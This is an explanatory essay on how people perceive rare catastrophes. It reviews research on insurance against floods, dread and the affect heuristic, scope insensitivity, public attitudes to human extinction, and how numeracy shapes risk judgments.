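The split also appears when more money is at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. An expert who can't give a precise probability might therefore expect more concern than one who can, at least from people who accept that the danger is real.

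Public reaction to an unlikely catastrophe could divide in the same way, with some people dismissing the danger and others worrying about it far more than its expected loss warrants. A stronger warning might lead the first group to take the danger seriously, but it would probably make the second group worry even more.

### The cost of paying attention

It can be sensible to ignore a risk if learning about it takes more effort than you expect the knowledge to be worth. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) modeled this idea in *Neglecting Disaster*. The people in their model weigh risks as economic theory recommends, but they must spend time, money or effort to discover the true probability of a rare event.

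If a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of $200,000 in flood damage, the expected loss is $200 a year, so a policy that costs $150 a year would leave the owner $50 better off on average. If she values her time at $20 an hour, two and a half hours spent reading flood maps and comparing insurers would use up the first year's gain. If she thinks she has only an even chance of finding such a policy, and would otherwise buy nothing, the search is worth $25 to her, or a little over an hour of her time.

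The model produces a threshold without anyone misjudging a probability. Suppose that insurance always costs three-quarters of the expected loss. If p is the probability of the loss and L is its size, the saving is a quarter of p × L. If S is the cost of searching, then searching is worthwhile only when:

p > 4S / L

With a search cost of $60 and a loss of $200,000, the threshold is 1.2 in 1,000, so the owner in the example should ignore the risk. If the possible loss were $2 million, the threshold would be ten times lower and she should investigate. A sensible threshold therefore falls as the loss grows, so someone who ignores every 1 in 1,000 chance, however bad the outcome, isn't using one.

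Real premiums are often higher than the expected loss because insurers have costs to cover. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), a draft on the same subject, accounts for this and for people's dislike of risk. A homeowner can ignore insurance, pay to search for information, or buy from the first insurer she finds. She should search only if she expects it to leave her better off than either alternative.

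Dislike of risk matters a lot when a loss would take most of what someone owns. The table below uses the common textbook assumption that losing half your wealth is equally bad however much you start with. The example is again a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200,000, and the premium is $150.

| Wealth before the loss | Wealth after an uninsured loss | Most the insurance is worth | Yearly gain from buying it |
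|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $277 | $127 |
| $250,000 | $50,000 | $402 | $252 |
| $210,000 | $10,000 | $638 | $488 |

An owner with $400,000 could use up the first year's gain by spending about six hours studying the risk. An owner with $210,000 would have to spend more than 24 hours, and what she learned might help her for years. The time it takes to study a risk is therefore a much better reason to ignore a loss you could absorb than one that would ruin you.

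The model also can't explain all the observed neglect. McClelland and colleagues' experiment didn't hide the probability from participants, so the zero bids must have had some other cause, unless even thinking about the numbers seemed too much trouble. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants looked for information about probabilities. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them when explaining their thinking. Making information easier to get won't help much if people don't think they need it.

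Another difficulty with calling neglect sensible is that people have to decide whether a risk is worth investigating before they know how likely it is, so they must start from a guess. Someone who wrongly believes that a flood can't reach her house will see no point in looking at the map that would correct her. Her decision is consistent with her beliefs, but it leaves her mistake uncorrected.

She could skip the search and rely on the price of insurance, which is evidence about the flood risk if competition keeps premiums close to insurers' costs. But Kunreuther and Pauly suspect that many people expect to be the customer who gets overcharged. An agent who spends hours trying to sell them a policy may even reinforce this expectation, because they assume the premium has to cover the agent's time.

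One remedy is to sell protection against several risks together. Suppose a homeowner ignores any yearly chance below 1 in 200. She would ignore each of five independent hazards with a 1 in 500 chance, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 100. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) applies the same reasoning to time by presenting the chance of a loss over many years.

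In the 1930s, American insurers began combining perils such as tornado, explosion and hail in a policy called Extended Coverage. Few people bought it until 1938, when a hurricane struck New England for the first time in a century. Many homeowners then wanted the policy, and many banks required it for a mortgage. It later became part of standard homeowners' insurance. This history supports bundling only up to a point, since combining the perils did not attract many buyers before the disaster.

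### Flood insurance after a flood

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used nationwide US records of large regional floods and insurance policies to measure how floods affect demand for flood insurance. Purchases rose sharply in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to their earlier level. According to the American Economic Association's (2016) summary of the research, this probably reflects a change in how people see the risk, because the government's flood insurance programme always offers cover and its prices don't usually change much after a flood.

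A flood is evidence about the risk, so buying insurance after one can be reasonable. Dropping the insurance a few years later is harder to justify. Suppose a town recorded two floods in 100 years and then has a third. The observed frequency rises from 2% to about 3%. After ten more dry years, it has fallen only to about 2.7%. But a resident who considers just the past ten years would see the frequency go from zero to 10% and then back to zero.

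Gallagher found that flood insurance purchases best fit a model in which people learn from floods but forget past ones or have incomplete information about them. In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher (2014) adds that homeowners seem to make less use of information from many years ago, even though detailed flood maps summarise the risk.

More recent work finds a similar pattern where flood insurance is voluntary. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* reports that a flood disaster declaration raises insurance take-up by 7% the following year. The effect then fades and is gone after five years, or sooner in inland states. If the increase is relative to the existing rate, a town with 100 policies would have about 107, so most uninsured households would still not buy insurance after a declared disaster.

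People may also buy insurance after a loss even when it gives them no new information about the odds. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes an online experiment in which researchers told participants the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and said that neither would change. Most participants (63%) made choices consistent with standard theory, but many uninsured participants bought insurance after suffering a loss.

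This could be a mistake, but Schwarcz suggests that someone who has just lived through an earthquake may know that the odds are the same and still worry constantly about the next one. Insurance can relieve some of that worry, so it is worth more to her than before. Schwarcz thinks mistakes explain most of the odd demand for catastrophe insurance, though not all of it. If he is right about the rest, people may buy more insurance because they worry more, without thinking a disaster has become more likely.

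The purchase records can't show whether individuals have thresholds. A flood might push a few people past their threshold and leave everyone else unaffected, or it might make everyone slightly more willing to buy. Total sales could rise and fall the same way in either case.

News of a disaster can evidently persuade some people it didn't affect to protect themselves, but a disaster has to happen somewhere first. Gallagher found that communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones increased their flood insurance purchases at a third of the rate of the flooded communities. A study of Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, attributed 81,000 additional policies over three years in unflooded counties to people learning from others.

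## Dread, and concern that does not grow with the number of deaths

The number of people a disaster kills is a poor guide to how much it alarms the public. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of plane crashes, which frighten people more than heart disease does, although heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more. Terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents attract similar attention. Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of death people picture when they think about a hazard. Rarity can't explain it, because the floods that householders ignore are also rare.

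### What makes a hazard frightening

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, handguns and nuclear power, by the risk of dying from them. According to *Rating the Risks*, an account of these studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did.

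The experts' scores closely followed the estimated number of deaths each hazard caused per year, while lay people's scores followed it only moderately. For nuclear power, the difference came largely from what lay people expected in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official analysis from the same decade, estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly and had a chance of about 1 in 2 million per year, which averages to fewer than two deaths per thousand years. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, so the study's figures aren't strictly comparable with the respondents'. But these respondents imagined a nuclear catastrophe far larger than the analysts thought credible, so they clearly weren't neglecting the possibility of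 one.

Few of the other hazards can kill many people at once, so the researchers looked for further explanations. They had people rate each hazard on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far personal skill can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
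- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on all of them. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and less dreadful.

The nine ratings overlap, because people usually think a risk they take voluntarily is also well understood and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the variation in a larger set. Two scores were enough, and later work usually calls them dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and fear it at a gut level. It scores high on unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, if it is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.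 Nuclear power was an outlier on both.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the hazards had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings. Two factors similar to those in the original study accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. The table shows average scores for five of the hazards. The last three columns use scales from 1 to 7.

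| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Kills many at once | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| X-rays | 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

These participants dreaded flying much more than driving, but they judged cars to be riskier than planes, which matches the number of people each kills. Someone who quotes only the dread ratings could claim that the public mistakenly thinks planes are riskier than cars.

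Across all 30 hazards, a one-unit increase in the dread factor was associated with about 4 more points of perceived risk, while a one-unit increase in the unfamiliarity factor was associated with about 4 fewer points. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed the nine scales separately, newer hazards seemed riskier, but so did hazards that the people exposed to them understood well. The unfamiliarity factor combines newness with poor understanding, which were related to perceived risk in opposite directions.

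By 2013, nuclear power had become much more familiar, dropping to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unfamiliarity factor, but its perceived risk still ranked second, behind handguns. People had apparently got used to the technology without coming to think it safe. These results are averages for small groups, though, and averaging can make opinions look more consistent than any one person's are.

### Feelings and memorable cases

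Slovic and others later explained much of this through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how risky something is by how good or bad it feels. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that people's emotional reactions to a risk can differ from their own assessment of it, and that the emotion often determines what they do. For example, a passenger can believe that flying is safer than driving and still feel afraid on a plane.

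If people use one overall feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology, information about its benefits should change how risky they think it is. Finucane and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Efendić and colleagues largely replicated the results in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), except that describing the benefits as low did not make the risks seem higher.

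Fox-Glassman and Weber had one group of people rate the risks of 30 hazards and another group rate the benefits. They found no correlation between perceived risks and benefits, but because nobody rated both, this result can't show whether the two are connected in one person's mind.

People also judge how common an event is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common events are easier to remember, but it misleads people when news coverage makes some deaths much more memorable than others. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many.

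The same habit can make people underestimate a hazard they have no memories of. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein observed that people find it hard to picture floods that have never occurred. They also warned that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier. For example, an engineer might list every way a reactor could fail in order to explain how improbable each one is, but the list also gives the audience failures to remember.

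The effect of availability on a wholly new danger is hard to predict. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that people neglect new risks and major catastrophes because they focus on risks with prominent historical examples. But a film or a detailed scenario can also give people an image of a danger that has never occurred.

### When the probability hardly matters

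Strong feelings can also make people react to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in a 2002 article of that title. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. A gruesome description of the cancer raised the amounts, but a tenfold difference in the risk changed them by much less than a factor of ten.

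The best-known experiment on this comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine facing either a loss of $20 or a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. These were the typical (median) answers:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
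| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but only 1.4 times as much when the outcome was an electric shock. Prospect theory can't easily explain both results, because it gives each probability the same weight whatever the outcome. Under the theory, the two ratios should be about the same. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight people give a probability depends on how emotional the outcome is. For an emotional outcome, the change from no chance to a small chance matters a great deal, and further increases matter little until the outcome is almost certain.

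One reason to be cautious about this result is that the shocks were imaginary. Another comes from *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), in which McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued that much of the difference arises because one outcome is money and the other isn't. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but 1% of a shock has no obvious price, even to someone who feels calm about the shock.

In another experiment in the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred cash to a kiss from a favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with thousands of people, did not reproduce that reversal, though it didn't test the paper's shock experiment.

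Probability neglect, in which people dread an outcome with little regard for how likely it is, is the opposite of treating a small chance as zero. Either response can leave people unmoved when an expert raises an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Those who dread the outcome may already be about as frightened as they will get. Together, the two responses could explain why bids for insurance against a rare loss split into two groups.

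#### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

People who avoid a risk out of dread may take a larger one instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 people had died because they drove instead of flying, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. He later estimated the toll over twelve months at about 1,500.

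Su and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They argued that driving nationwide had not risen as Gigerenzer's account required, and that the increase in fatal accidents was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also increased there. In their view, stress made people drive worse, and few of the extra deaths came from trips people would otherwise have made by plane.

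Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon supported Gigerenzer's side in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), attributing about 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, considerably more than he had estimated. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to the regional argument in *9/11, Act II* (2012). They found that driving increased most in states close to New York and in states with many highways, and that road deaths rose more where driving rose more.

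Some people probably died because they avoided flying, but the estimates vary too much to support a precise number. The deaths are also ambiguous evidence of probability neglect, because travellers in October 2001 had good reason to think another hijacking was more likely than before, and longer airport queues made flying less convenient even for people who weren't afraid.

### More deaths, much the same concern

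People often don't respond fully to the size of a catastrophe, which makes their insensitivity to probability matter more. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for nets over oil ponds to prevent migratory birds from drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

This is scope insensitivity, meaning that concern rises little or not at all as the number harmed rises. The bird study exaggerates the effect. Its descriptions also gave these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages had little reason to give very different answers. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found some response to quantity in most of them, though a statistically detectable response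 can still be far less than proportional.

Feelings may again be part of the reason. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by calculation from valuing by feeling, and argue that feeling responds relatively little to quantity. In one experiment, people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, the average offer rose from about $12 for one to about $23 for four. When photographs represented them, it was about $19 in both cases, apparently because one panda evoked nearly as much feeling as four.

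Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for people's reduced sensitivity to large losses of life. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. Presumably people were judging the proportion saved, and 9,000 out of 290,000 looks small.

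Slovic also linked numbing to the finding that people give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave an average of $2.38 from a $5 payment after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. This evidence now looks weak. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found only a very small average effect across many studies, and Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no effect when they repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people. But scope insensitivity doesn't depend on this effect, since people could care equally about one victim and a million without preferring the one.

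Scope insensitivity could lead people to give a catastrophe too little attention even when they overweight its small probability. The worst year of Hazard B kills 1,000 times as many people as a normal year of Hazard A. If we assume for illustration that concern grows only with the square root of the number of deaths, that year would concern people only about 32 times as much. Multiplied by B's 1 in 1,000 chance, that is about 3% of the concern A gets. Even if people gave that chance eight times its proper weight, as the usual formula for probability weighting predicts, B would get only about a quarter as much concern as A.

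In most of these experiments, each person saw only one quantity. That makes the results more relevant to public warnings, because people usually hear about one catastrophe at a time and have nothing to compare its size with.

### The last fifth of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, applied this research to global risks early on, in his chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that availability leads people to discount disasters they have never seen, and that scope insensitivity makes them feel little more about the death of everyone than about far fewer deaths. He also suspected that people think about human extinction differently from ordinary deaths, so that someone who would never hurt a child might muse that the species doesn't deserve to survive. He was extrapolating from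 studies of birds and donations, because nobody had yet run such experiments on extinction.

Schubert and colleagues did so a decade later, with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

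If you count only deaths, going from nobody dying to 80% of people dying is a worse step than going from 80% to everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion. Parfit nonetheless thought the second step was worse, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would lose its whole future if everyone died. Schubert and colleagues describe anyone who judges the second step worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They also changed the question in four ways to see what affected people's answers.

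| Version of the question | UK: found extinction uniquely bad | US: found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, much better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the long term. The zebra and sterility versions reduce the immediate suffering, and more people notice that a species is ending, though the sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample. Oxford students answered much as the general public did, with 37% choosing the last step in the original question and 77% in the version where the future was very good.

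Some of the shift in answers may reflect new information rather than the correction of an oversight. People who read the original question didn't learn whether the surviving 20% would recover. Those who read the version with the very good future learned that the survivors would recover and that their descendants would have no wars or crime. Someone who doubted both could sensibly answer the two versions differently. Among people who had made reducing extinction risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the original question found extinction uniquely bad even without this information.

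People can also think extinction is bad without ranking it above other problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance to society. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

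Many people probably ranked extinction near first or near last, which that average does not show. The standard deviation of the ranks people gave to extinction was 2.73, the largest for any issue. It would have been about 2.29 if people had spread their answers evenly over all eight positions, and a larger figure means that answers were bunched towards the top and bottom.

The position also depends on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked another American sample about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, and most thought something could be done about it. In both American samples, only about 7% said extinction would be a good outcome, but roughly a quarter called it neither good nor bad, which gives Yudkowsky's suspicion some support.

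People ranked extinction low even though they thought there was a real chance of it. The median American estimate was a 5% chance within 100 years, and the median in a Chinese sample was 15% this century. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance over a century equals an average of 4 million expected deaths a year, more than three times the number who die on the roads. The typical American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before it became the top priority, and the typical Chinese respondent said 40%. These answers aren't necessarily mistaken, because a government should also consider how much its money would reduce a risk, and people may reasonably think they know how to improve a hospital but not how to prevent extinction.

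Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a risk that could kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they would divide resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare. In the other, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The training didn't change their priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants, so the training may have made them estimate more carefully without making the issue seem more urgent.

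The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score means the participant favoured reducing extinction risk, one group averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68. Neither group had received the lesson or the comparison with a city, so the difference probably came from the samples or the surrounding questions.

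### A dreaded risk with no past victims

Suppose scientists warn of a danger that is frightening, uncontrollable and new, but has never killed anyone. This research predicts that many people will say they are worried, especially just after they hear a vivid description, but will rank the danger below problems whose victims they can name. Pollsters who ask about it alone should find more support for action than those who ask people to choose between it and healthcare. Raising the estimated probability from 1% to 5%, or the possible toll from a billion deaths to everyone, should change people's answers much less than it changes the expected loss.

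Between warnings, concern should fade, because no anniversaries, survivors or photographs remind people of the danger. A first accident could change this even if it did little direct harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that it imposed huge costs on the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that the technology was out of control. The prediction that concern will fade would be wrong if worry and priority both stayed high for years without an accident. That would suggest that repeated warnings and fictional disasters can largely substitute for real victims in keeping people concerned.

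## Numeracy and what it changes

Warnings about unlikely catastrophes often include a number, and many people find them hard to use. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. More numerate people avoid several common mistakes about small chances, but there is little sign that they worry more about large dangers. On some politically charged risks, they seem to disagree with each other slightly more than other people do. This suggests that low numeracy is not the main reason the public neglects catastrophes, and that better maths teaching would not be enough to solve the problem.

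### How researchers test numeracy

Researchers usually measure numeracy with a handful of word problems. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer tried one widely used 11-question test on 463 well-educated adults aged 40 and over, and described it in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (2001). In one question, the chance of getting a disease is 10%, and respondents work out how many people would be expected to get it, first out of 100 and then out of 1,000. The answers are 10 and 100.

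In another question, people have to pick the biggest risk from 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues report in *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012) that about 20% of the educated adults tested failed questions on the size of risks. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 is a bigger risk than 1 in 100, because 1,000 is the bigger number, would find a danger more alarming as it became less likely.

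The Lipkus test is still too easy to separate people who are good with numbers from people who are excellent. In one study at Florida State University, most students got more than 80% of the questions right. Cokely and colleagues therefore devised the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. In one, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, 50% brown and 30% white. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, while a mushroom of another colour has a 5% chance. Test-takers must work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red.

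It helps to imagine 1,000 mushrooms. Of these, 200 are red, and 20% of them, or 40, are poisonous. The other 800 include 5% that are poisonous, which is also 40. That makes 80 poisonous mushrooms, half of them red, so the answer is 50%. A tempting wrong answer is 20%, but that is the chance that a red mushroom is poisonous. (Counting imaginary cases doesn't help everyone. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* cites a study in which it helped only one of four groups.)

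Cokely and colleagues gave the Lipkus and Berlin numeracy tests to 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former university students. They averaged 9.7 out of 11 on the first but only 1.6 out of 4 on the second. The Berlin scores predicted how well people understood everyday risks, such as those in weather forecasts and claims about medical treatments, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence. This isn't evidence that numerate people pay more attention to risks, because someone can understand a flood forecast and still do nothing about it.

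### How many adults have low numeracy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests the skills of adults aged 16 to 65 about once a decade. The table gives the average numeracy results from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

| Level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
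|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Use common fractions and percentages in one or two steps |
| 2 | 30.6% | Do calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Solve problems that involve several conditions or sources of data |
| 4 | 12.2% | Solve complex problems in unfamiliar contexts |
| 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports a claim |

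On average, 25% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy, with shares ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. Adults at Level 1 can use common percentages, but many would probably struggle with a less common one, such as a 0.01% yearly chance of disaster. This is an inference from the description of the level, since the results don't report separately on very small probabilities.

The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* gives a higher figure of 31% from the same survey, because it counts adults who scored low in either literacy or numeracy. This share rose significantly over about ten years in 11 of the 27 countries with comparable results, including the United States, where it is now 37%. Ageing populations and immigration explain part of the change. Numeracy isn't reliably improving, so anyone who writes public warnings should plan for readers' current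 skills.

### Percentages, counts and jelly beans

In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Ellen Peters and colleagues compared people with high and low numeracy scores in four experiments. In one, people judged the risk that a psychiatric patient would become violent after leaving hospital. Some read that 10% of similar patients became violent, and others read that 10 out of every 100 did.

According to Peters's slides, hosted by the research institute Decision Research, less numerate people who read the percentage rated the risk at 2.5 on average, while the other three groups' averages were between 3.7 and 3.9. Perhaps people picture ten violent patients when they read "10 out of every 100", but less numerate readers have little to picture when they read "10%". The experiment had only about 46 participants, though.

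In another of the experiments, people chose between two bowls of jelly beans, hoping to draw a red one. The large bowl held 100 beans, 9 of them red, and the small bowl held 10 beans, 1 of them red. The small bowl offered better odds, 10% instead of 9%. Less numerate people were more likely to choose the large one, apparently because it had more red beans. According to the British Psychological Society, differences in general intelligence did not explain the result.

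Psychologists call this mistake ratio bias. It is closely related to denominator neglect, which means focusing on how many times something happens while largely ignoring how many times it could have happened. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated the riskiness of 11 causes of death. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

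Yamagishi took both figures from lay people's guesses in an earlier study, so neither was a real death rate. The decimal may also have influenced the ratings, since 24.14 people are hard to picture. But if people neglect denominators when they read about a catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance would sound worse as 10 in 10,000, and worse still as 1,000 in a million.

Zhu and Feldman repeated all four of Peters's experiments with 860 Americans recruited online. More numerate people were again less prone to ratio bias. They were also less influenced by whether a description gave the positive or negative side of the same figure, such as the share of exam answers a student got right or wrong. The result for percentages and frequencies appeared only when Zhu and Feldman used everyone's full numeracy score, which keeps more information than the original researchers' division of people into high and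 low groups. That finding therefore has some support but is probably weak.

All these effects were small. In the experiment on positive and negative descriptions, the influence of numeracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's ratings. The jelly-bean relationship was about as strong as if 27% of less numerate people and 13% of more numerate people had chosen the wrong bowl.

#### A mistake that numerate people make more often

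The fourth experiment found an error that was more common among numerate people. Some participants rated how attractive they found a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and 29 chances of winning nothing. Others rated the same bet, except that the 29 other outcomes lost them 5 cents. This lowers the bet's average value from $1.75 to about $1.71, but the more numerate participants rated the worse bet as more attractive. They probably compared $9 with 5 cents, which made $9 feel like a lot.

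Zhu and Feldman replicated the result, and *The loss‐bet paradox* (Peters, Fennema and Tiede, 2018) found it among accountants and actuaries. These professionals can certainly calculate the value of a simple bet, so they probably made the mistake because nobody asked them to calculate it. Similarly, a numerate reader might find a small chance of catastrophe alarming or trivial depending on which other number appears next to it.

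### Concern about climate change and nuclear power

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested the idea that people who are better with numbers are more concerned about serious but abstract dangers. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, answered questions about basic science and solved 14 maths problems. One problem was to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

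More numerate people were slightly less concerned about climate change. The correlation was −0.09, so numeracy accounted for less than 1% of the differences in concern. This link is too weak to say that numeracy made people complacent, but there is no sign that it made them more worried.

People's values mattered far more than their science literacy or numeracy. Kahan and colleagues compared people who favoured clear social ranks and little interference with individuals to people who favoured equality and collective action. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. As science literacy and numeracy increased, concern rose slightly in the second group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly in the first (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores.

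The gap also widened with higher scores when the researchers asked about nuclear power, which is a better comparison for an unlikely catastrophe than climate change is. The argument over climate change is mostly not about a small probability, so the climate finding alone might not apply to unlikely catastrophes.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have good personal reasons to agree with their friends and coworkers about risks like climate change. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expresses anxiety about it might lose friends at work. People who are good with numbers may be better at finding evidence for what their group already believes. The researchers called this their best provisional understanding and said it needed experimental testing.

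Because the correlations within each group were small, most of the gap must also have existed among less numerate people. The survey can't show that numeracy caused the extra disagreement, because people who score well on maths problems may also read more political news, for example. But it is good evidence against the idea that Americans disagreed about climate change mainly because many of them couldn't understand the numbers.

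### Attempts to repeat the "motivated numeracy" experiment

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed people the results of an imaginary skin cream trial and asked whether the cream helped.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Someone who notices only that 223 is the largest number would think it worked, neglecting the denominator much as people did with the cancer figures. As expected, more numerate people were considerably better at this problem.

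Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. Their answers differed according to their politics and were less accurate overall. The political gap was largest among the most numerate people, who seemed to use their skill selectively. This effect is called motivated numeracy, which implies that people are protecting their political identity. But someone with other reasons to think that gun bans work could sensibly recheck a table that suggests they don't, and a numerate person is more likely to notice something they missed the first time.

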